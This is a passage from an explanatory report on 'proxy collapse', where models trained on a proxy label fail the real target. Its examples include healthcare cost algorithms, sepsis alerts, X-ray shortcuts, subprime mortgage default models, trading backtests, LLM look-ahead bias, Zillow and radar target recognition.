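| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of total spending captured about 40% more of the chronic conditions and nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group. An engineer who judged the three models by how well they predicted spending would have picked the one worst at finding illness. This was a realistic risk because in 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

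Doctors had some say in enrolment but did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret this as a small correction, but their p-value for the difference is 0.83, so it could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

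The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That result comes from stored records and does not show how enrolment changed in practice. In 2019 the researchers were planning to work with the manufacturer to include better labels in a future version.

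Removing features can also help when the label stays the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on synthetic hospital data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They compared two models that predicted future spending. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics such as age, sex and race.

The researchers then compared how many patients each model would enrol who went on to have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, as the researchers' theorem on biased labels would suggest. It also enrolled more Black patients.

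Compared with the smaller model, the larger one passes the checks for proxy collapse, at least in synthetic data designed to resemble the real records. But the researchers removed 22 features at once, so the test does not show which of them caused the damage. Unlike the commercial algorithm, the larger model also used race.

### Stroke records and access to care

Like the diabetes label, a recorded stroke diagnosis depends on who gets care. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Thomas (2019) reports in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* that the strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which make little sense as causes of stroke.

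However, these events identify people who use health care often. The researchers had billing codes rather than a direct record of who had suffered a stroke. A code appears only if a patient sees a doctor, gets the right tests and receives the diagnosis. Insurance, time off work and doctors' biases can affect those steps. A model trained on the codes may therefore score someone who visits doctors often above someone at greater risk who rarely does.

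This explanation is plausible, but the case does not pass the checks for proxy collapse. Without a separate measure of stroke, nobody can tell how many strokes the model would miss or whether another model would do better. The spending study could answer the equivalent questions because the hospital had test results as well as bills. Even test results would not entirely remove the problem, because patients have to reach a clinic to have a blood test.

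### How treatment made asthma look protective

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home.

One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

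The label recorded whether patients died under the care they received, but the target was the danger they would have faced without hospital care. The records did not show which patients would have died without treatment, so the label understated the danger for those whom doctors treated most aggressively.

Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the pneumonia project, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still rejected the neural networks for use with patients because they could not inspect what the networks had learned and feared other mistakes like the asthma rule.

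Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that displays the effect of each feature as a graph. It learned the same pattern for asthma, but people could see and remove it. Recognising the error still depended on doctors who knew that asthma is dangerous for patients with pneumonia. With a less familiar condition, people might have mistaken a similar pattern for a real effect.

The asthma rule was a near miss, not a demonstrated proxy collapse. The explicit rule is good evidence that the model followed the label where the label differed from the target. But nobody sent the patients with asthma home, so there is no measurement of whether doing so would have harmed them.

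### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Scanners, settings and markings can reveal which hospital an image came from. If a disease is much more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital's identity becomes a shortcut feature, like the scanner tag in the earlier example.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of those from the other two.

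A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana images included few cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 figure is fairly uncertain, but the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Networks could also identify, with more than 99.9% accuracy, which of the two training hospitals an image came from. The hospital alone was very useful for predicting the label. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861.

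A network that can recognise a hospital may not use that ability to diagnose pneumonia, so the researchers changed how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme example in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, many researchers built datasets by taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any visible difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis.

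DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such datasets. The networks' AUC was as high as 0.995 on held-out images from the same sources, but as low as 0.70 on images from other hospitals. The networks were often sensitive to areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Moving these markers from one image to another changed the predictions.

Both studies pass the three checks for proxy collapse. They used external images to test whether the models could still detect disease after the shortcut's link to the label had changed. The experiments on disease rates and image markers showed that the models relied on the shortcuts, and the models performed worse than they had at the original hospitals. Both studies used research models, so they do not show how often the same failure reaches patients.

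Many newer medical models have never been tested in a comparable way. In *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI for gynaecological cancers and found that most studies use old records, often from a single hospital. They cite a review of ultrasound models for pelvic cancers in which 95% of the studies had a substantial risk of bias and only five studies tested the model on outside data.

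A drop in accuracy at another hospital does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut. Bakir and colleagues describe a model that detects ovarian cancer from routine laboratory tests. Its AUC was 0.949 on internal test data but 0.882 and 0.884 on patients from two other hospitals. The model might depend on something peculiar to the first hospital, or the other hospitals' patients might simply be harder to diagnose. It would take an experiment like swapping the X-ray markers to tell which explanation is right.

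General-purpose language models raise a different problem, because researchers often evaluate them by whether they agree with doctors. In one study that Bakir and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT 5.0 read summaries of 599 patients with gynaecological cancer. It agreed with the hospital's team of specialists on the cancer's stage in 77.0% of cases. Its advice differed from theirs on chemotherapy in 8.2% of cases and on targeted drugs in 6.8%.

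The specialists' decision is a reasonable proxy for good treatment, but the study did not measure whether patients did better. A model could score well by repeating the team's mistakes, or lose points for avoiding them. The results therefore provide no evidence either way about proxy collapse. The model also worked from the summaries, so it did not have to interpret scans and tissue samples, where an image model might take a shortcut.

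### Sepsis alerts that follow the clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is meant to warn clinicians before they would otherwise notice sepsis, so a correct alert has little value if they have already started treatment.

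Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic's own fact sheet lists AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*).

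The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, the patients an alert was most likely to help.

The label may explain part of the gap between the two sets of figures. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan study also used changes in patients' condition to decide when sepsis began.

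In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how well the model worked before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

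The table shows how the results changed as they excluded later predictions. The last two columns use the hospital's threshold for an alert.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

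The sepsis model was no better than guessing in the period when a warning would have been most useful. Its inputs included antibiotics, so clinicians' own actions could raise a patient's score. An antibiotic order is a shortcut feature that predicts the label well because clinicians tend to treat people they think have sepsis, but it cannot reveal a case they don't yet suspect.

Some of the decline occurs because prediction is harder earlier in a stay, when the record contains less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

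To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had acted, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier prediction might therefore account for about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 decline, and its reliance on clinicians' behaviour could explain the other 0.06.

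The case clearly passes two of the checks. The researchers measured performance on unsuspected sepsis separately, and they found that the model added nothing useful to existing practice. The evidence that the model tracked clinicians' suspicion is weaker, because the comparison model differed in other ways. Proxy collapse probably explains part of the failure, but the lack of early information also contributed.

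The alerts also came late at two county emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to them. The median warning time was 0 minutes, and the model detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

### What changed in the newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

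In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the original and updated models on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, the updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Excluding predictions made after clinicians had acted lowered the updated model's range only slightly, to 0.80–0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

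At the University of Michigan, the new model's AUC before clinicians acted was 0.80, compared with the 0.47 Kamran and colleagues found for the original. The two studies used different patients and definitions of sepsis, so the difference is not an exact measure of the improvement. But when both models were tested on the same patients, the new one performed better at all four health systems.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

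Clinicians at the four health systems could see the new model's alerts, which may have influenced their behaviour. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the model's alerts from clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England. Across 198,494 visits, the model's AUC was 0.89 using Sepsis-3, a common research definition of sepsis. The AUC did not fall when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

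However, it fell to 0.75, still well above chance, for predictions made before the first lactate test. Clinicians often order this test because they suspect sepsis, so some of the model's apparent accuracy may still come from their judgement.

The mix of patients also affects the AUC. In the silent test, the emergency department sent patients home after 68% of visits, and only 0.3% of those patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A patient with sepsis is easier to distinguish from someone with a minor injury than from another seriously ill patient. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

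The results also depend on how predictions are scored. Most of these studies use each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or during the whole stay if it never did. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the new model with this method, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The higher figure measures how well the model picks out the right patients at some point before sepsis begins, while the lower one better reflects how much a clinician can learn from a single score.

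The evidence does not show proxy collapse in the second version, which can identify some patients before clinicians act and outperforms the model it replaced. None of these studies was designed to show whether its alerts save lives, so that remains unknown.

The Sepsis-3 label used to train and test the new model still depends on clinicians, because a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after they order a culture and give antibiotics. If the model detects sepsis that nobody treats, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm. If an alert persuades a clinician to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, the evaluation may count a success even if there was no infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals introduced the new model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

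The label may also set the start of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians reading about a few selected cases may be quicker to suspect sepsis than those on a busy ward. But if their judgement is right, an alert two hours before the recorded onset could still come five hours after treatment should have started.

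## Where has proxy collapse appeared in finance?

The best-documented case in finance is American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders' behaviour changed what a good credit score implied about a borrower. Weaker cases come from trading, where people use a strategy's past returns as a proxy for its future returns. Loans and trades eventually produce a gain or a loss, so people can often measure the target separately from the proxy.

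### Mortgages that looked safe on paper

A lender can judge a mortgage applicant by hard information, which is easy to record and verify, such as a credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home). It can also collect soft information, which is difficult to document. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the applicant's job security and upcoming expenses as examples.

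Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders stopped collecting soft information as securitisation spread. In securitisation, lenders sell their loans to investors, who then bear the losses from defaults. The study covers subprime mortgages, which go mostly to people with recent credit problems. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

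The argument has five steps:

1. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to pay staff to look into the borrower's circumstances.
2. Investors cannot verify what the staff learned, so the price they pay for a loan depends only on the hard information.
3. A lender that expects to sell a loan gets the same price for a reliable borrower as for a risky one with the same recorded details. Collecting soft information costs money and no longer earns any.
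4. Lenders stop collecting it, and more risky borrowers get loans.
5. A model fitted to older loans keeps predicting the old default rate for borrowers with those recorded details.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50% chance. A lender that checks job security will reject the 20, and 5% of its loans will default. If another lender approves all 100 without checking, 14% will default. A model trained on the first lender's loans will predict a 5% default rate for both lenders.

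Interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006, so lenders were increasingly setting rates by hard information alone. Rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information matters most.

Rajan and colleagues tested the effect on predictions by fitting a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. Its features included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and loan type. They then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors they report.

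| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of actual rate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The model predicted a much lower default rate for 2006 loans than for 2001 loans, although the actual rate had doubled. The rise in the average subprime borrower's credit score from 611 to 636 over those years probably contributed to the lower prediction.

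### Other explanations for the missed defaults

Rajan and colleagues tested whether the model was simply bad at predicting new loans. They used only loans from earlier years to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was less widespread. For loans with little documentation of the borrower's income or assets, the average error was close to zero.

Falling house prices are a more serious alternative explanation, because they make it harder for struggling borrowers to sell or refinance. They cannot explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, since national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made. For later loans, the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier data, which cut the average error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. When they then gave the model the actual change in house prices over the following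 two years, which no lender could have known in advance, the error fell to 6.1 points.

Rajan and colleagues summarise this as about half the error remaining. For 2006 loans, the remaining error was 40% of the refitted model's error and only about a quarter of the original error. For 2005 loans, the same two changes cut the error from 14.7 points to 4.9. For 2004 loans, refitting alone cut it from 7.8 points to 5.2 for loans with little documentation and 3.5 for fully documented ones. Outdated data and house prices therefore account for most of the error in the two worst years, and outdated data accounts for much of the error's growth in earlier years. The refitted model still predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006.

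If missing soft information caused the errors, they should also be larger for borrowers who gave lenders little paperwork. For 2006 loans, the average error was 20.1 points with low documentation and 9.8 points with full documentation. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in much the same areas, so local house prices are unlikely to explain the gap. But the difference was not significant for loans from 2001 and 2002.

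Interest rates at each credit score narrowed. They should have spread out if the cheaper funding from securitisation had made riskier loans worthwhile, because lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more. In a separate dataset, drops in credit scores soon after getting a loan were more common among people with high scores. If borrowers had inflated their scores before applying, these drops should have been most common among people with low scores.

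*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) is the main challenge to the securitisation account. Kiefer and Mayock used millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, both ordinary and subprime. They trained models on the loans from each year and tested them on every other year. Both a standard statistical model and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, could be very inaccurate, even after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared.

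Kiefer and Mayock think the link between a borrower's recorded details and later events, such as a fall in house prices, changes over time. About 12% of 2007 mortgages defaulted within two years, compared with 1.4% of 2015 home-purchase mortgages. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made the standard model more stable but did little to stabilise the random forest.

Their results show that default models can fail without private securitisation, but securitisation may still have done harm before 2007. Lenders also kept selling loans through government-backed programmes after 2008, so they may still have had an incentive to neglect soft information.

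The subprime case passes the first and third checks for proxy collapse, because defaults are a separate measure of risk and the model's predictions were worse than they had been for loans from 1999 and 2000. The evidence for the second is good but indirect. The errors were largest where soft information should matter most, but nobody could observe that information directly.

The optimisation pressure came from lenders, not from training. In the published version of their study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) say lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the characteristics reported to investors, even if unreported ones were bad. This is close to Goodhart's law in its original sense. Economists also call it an example of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that relationships in past data can break down when people's incentives change.

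More historical data might not have helped, because most of it came from a period when lenders behaved differently. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its forecast of defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the losses had begun.

### Loans nobody made and crimes nobody reported

Default models are also trained on selective labels, because a lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. The subprime case shows that this matters even when a lender uses the model only on approved loans, because the model learns the default rate among people the old approval process accepted. Its predictions therefore depend on that process staying the same.

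Lenders sometimes guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. If the guesses come from approved applicants with similar records, they repeat the original problem. A lender could instead approve a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, but it would have to accept the losses.

The default label is also a short-term proxy. Credit scores in the subprime study ranked people by their chance of a bad credit event, even a single missed payment, in the next two years. Rajan and colleagues cite a 1993 finding that the scores were about 25% less able to predict mortgage defaults over three to five years. A mortgage can last for decades, so a model could predict its two-year label well and still be poor at predicting whether the loan will be repaid.

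Models that detect money laundering have a harder label problem. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, but they often do not learn whether a report led to evidence of a crime. A bank that trains a model on its past reports therefore teaches it to predict what its investigators found suspicious.

Suppose 200 of a bank's customers launder money, half through cash deposits and half through false invoices. The bank's old rules look only for large cash deposits. Investigators review the resulting alerts and report 300 customers, of whom 90 are launderers. A model that reproduces these reports perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but 70% of the people it flagged would be innocent. It would also miss 110 of the 200 launderers, including everyone who used false invoices.

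If investigators then review only the model's alerts, the next set of labels will have the same gap. The bank could discover the problem by investigating some customers at random, but laundering is so rare that it might need a very large sample. Without such a check, there is good reason to suspect label bias in these models, but no independent measure of crime to establish proxy collapse.

### Choosing the luckiest trading strategy

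Traders often backtest a strategy, which means calculating how much money it would have made in the past. If they backtest many strategies and keep the one with the best result, they select partly for luck.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) compares selective reporting of backtests to a fraud in which a swindler emails 10,240 people, telling half that the stock market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month, the swindler drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and divides the rest in half again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts and may be ready to hand over their savings. An analyst who reports one successful backtest and hides the failures gives investors similarly misleading evidence, even if the analyst believes in the strategy.

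Investors often judge strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. With one year of data, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Choosing the best of N such strategies is another case of the best-of-n problem, but here every strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, so the winning score is entirely due to luck.

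Bailey and colleagues approximate the best score from N independent strategies as:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ)Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γZ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. For ten strategies, the formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, although the true ratio of every strategy is zero. A strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and the best of 128 independent strategies would have an average Sharpe ratio of more than 2.6.

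A longer backtest reduces the effect of luck. With y years of data, the expected best score is divided by √y. After 45 independent attempts on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio would still average about 1. An investor therefore cannot judge the winning score without knowing how many strategies the analyst tried.

In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that traded on certain days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that didn't account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. Many versions made nearly the same trades, so 8,800 independent strategies would probably have produced a higher best ratio.

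A strategy selected for its backtest can do as well in future as the others. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies with random returns, split each record in half and chose the strategy with the best first half. Its Sharpe ratio was typically about 1.7 in the first half and averaged zero in the second. The backtest was no help in choosing a strategy, but selecting on it did not lower later performance, because choosing at random would have done no better.

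The result changes if good periods tend to lead to bad ones. A second simulation adjusted every strategy's returns to have the same average over the whole record. A strategy that did unusually well in the first half then had to do badly in the second, so choosing the best backtest produced losses. The same pattern appeared when gains gradually reversed, with half of any deviation disappearing after about 138 observations.

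Bailey and colleagues conclude from this that good results from an uncontrolled search are a sign of negative future returns, which is too strong as a general rule. The first adjustment forces the reversal by construction, and the second depends on how quickly real gains reverse. Crowded trades and bursting bubbles can cause reversals, but the simulations do not show how often this happens.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, examined 888 strategies developed on Quantopian, an online trading platform. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a developer had run, the larger the gap between backtested and later performance tended to be.

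That second finding supports the explanation based on repeated selection. But random noise would also produce a weak correlation and a disappointing result, even if choosing the higher score did no harm. To show proxy collapse, researchers would need to find that strategies chosen by backtest did worse than a stated alternative, such as strategies chosen at random or after fewer trials.

### Language models that remember the market

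A backtest can also mislead when the model's training data includes the outcome. Language models learn from both old news and later articles about how the market reacted, so a model asked to forecast an old share price from an old headline may recall the result instead of predicting it. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. It matters in practice because people have begun to let these models trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure of more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents at the broker Robinhood by September 2026.

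Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test for this kind of memory in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model with training data up to December 2023, only a company's name, stock symbol and a date. The model had to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down".

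Kodak's shares rose by about 318% during trading on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan. Given only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. Average recall was well above zero for the years covered by the training data, then fell almost to zero the following year.

The researchers next asked the model to judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company. In the years before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in its judgement, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the difference in returns grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The recall answers also predicted returns without a headline, but only where recall was strong.

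The effect of recall on the headline forecasts disappeared in 2024, as expected under the memory explanation. This is limited evidence, because recall was close to zero for nearly every company by then, which left little variation to test. In a second task, predicting investment spending from company earnings calls, a similar increase in recall strengthened the forecasts by about 12%. The size of the problem therefore depends on the task.

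*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to returns after the training cutoff. It tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded large technology-heavy American stocks in mid-2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second.

In the later period, every agent's total return fell by between 50% and 72%, and its Sharpe ratio fell by between 51% and 62%. The agents therefore kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns, although Li and colleagues describe the returns as collapsing to "a statistical zero".

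Two other experiments suggest memory played a part. In the first, GPT-4o and two other leading models of the time answered questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Their average accuracy ranged from 85% for share prices to 93% for the effects of news. In the second, the researchers altered the information the agents received, for instance by removing important events or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

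Not every change to the inputs should alter a decision, so some of those predictions might have stayed the same for good reasons. The comparison of returns also covers only two six-month periods. Different companies did well in each period, and the agents' developers may have tuned their designs on the earlier market.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that learning past prices can reduce skill. Li and colleagues trained two smaller models on financial data from 2020 to 2022. On data from that period, one model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. On unseen data, their accuracy was 22% and 18% lower than before the extra training.

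This experiment is the clearest case of proxy collapse among the trading studies, because a separate measure of forecasting skill, accuracy on unseen data, fell compared with the original models. The trained models' predictions closely resembled historical patterns, which suggests they were tracking remembered prices, although ordinary overfitting to a small set of stocks would look much the same. The five trading agents' returns may have dropped only because the backtest had exaggerated their skill, rather than because they lost any.

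Earlier research cited by Gao, Jiang and Yan found that hiding company names or telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent recall. Testing only on events after the model's training cutoff does prevent it, but for a new model that period is short. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes a more computationally demanding approach, training a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year on about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The model with a 2020 cutoff became steadily worse at predicting text from after that year, as expected if no later text leaked into its training.

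### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, an American property website, used algorithms to help decide how much to offer for homes that it planned to repair and resell within months. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business and cut about 25% of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

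The Zillow case passes the first check for proxy collapse, because resale prices measure the result separately from the forecasts. It also passes the third if the comparison is with not buying the homes. It does not pass the second, because the algorithm was supposed to forecast sale prices, which are close to what Zillow needed to know, and there is no public evidence that it tracked something else.

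Ordinary forecast errors could have caused large losses because owners choose whether to accept an offer, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a company's forecasts are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5% of a home's value. The company offers exactly what it thinks each home is worth. If owners know the true value and accept only offers above it, the company will overpay by an average of 4%, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home.

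A test on all homes would show an average error of zero and miss this problem. If Zillow relied on such a test, overall accuracy was a poor proxy for profit on the homes it bought, but confirming that it did would take the company's internal records. Buying more homes would not have solved the problem either, because errors about individual houses partly cancel out across many purchases, but an error about where the whole market is heading affects all of them. On the public evidence, forecast error and the winner's curse explain Zillow's losses better than proxy collapse does.

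## Where has proxy collapse appeared in national security?

An intelligence agency may never learn whether a person it flagged was planning an attack, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. If the agency does find out, it may keep the answer secret. This makes it hard for insiders, and usually impossible for outsiders, to measure the target separately from the proxy. The clearest evidence in this field comes from public radar images of vehicles, for which the right answers are also public. The evidence for many better-known cases comes from leaked slides, an official's remarks or anonymous sources.

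### Rare events and few confirmed cases

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, 10 of whom are planning an attack. Its test flags 90% of the planners and 1% of everyone else. That amounts to 9 planners and about 10,000 innocent people, so a flagged person has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being a planner.

A flagged person is still much more likely to be a planner than someone picked at random, whose chance is only 1 in 100,000. The test would also look excellent by the usual measure, with an AUC of about 0.945. But for even half of the flagged people to be planners, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%. Accuracy is a worse guide than AUC. The test classifies 99% of people correctly, while a model that never flags anyone classifies 99.999% correctly, so an engineer who selected models by accuracy would choose the model that never flags anyone.

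A test can track its target as well as the evidence allows and still produce many false alarms, so false alarms are not in themselves proxy collapse. The greater danger is having so few confirmed cases to learn from. Suppose the agency has ten known planners and holds 5,000 yes-or-no facts about each person, all unrelated to terrorism, independent of one another and true of half the population. By chance, about ten of these facts will have the same value for all ten planners. A rule that flags anyone with all ten values will catch every known planner and flag only about 0.1% of everyone else. It will also catch only about 0.1% of future planners, because all ten facts are shortcut features.

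Adversaries make this worse, since someone who guesses which signals the agency looks for can change them without changing their plans. The agency also confirms cases mostly among the people it chooses to investigate, so its labels are selective in the same way as a lender's.

### Recognising vehicles by the ground around them

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images of the ground from radio echoes, day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten types of military vehicle. Deep networks now identify about 99% of its test images correctly.

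The vehicles in MSTAR stood on flat grassland, and the training and test images show similar ground. Radar engineers use the word "clutter" for echoes from the ground and vegetation. The clutter differs between vehicle types, perhaps because the plants where each one stood differed in height or moisture, so a network can use it to identify the vehicle.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks do this. ("ATR" stands for automatic target recognition, and "non-causality" is their term for relying on features that merely accompany the vehicle.) They divided each image into the vehicle (T), its radar shadow (S) and the clutter (C). They then replaced different combinations of these regions with noise and recorded v, the network's score for the correct vehicle type. The contribution of clutter is its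 Shapley value, a weighted average of how much v rises when the clutter becomes visible:

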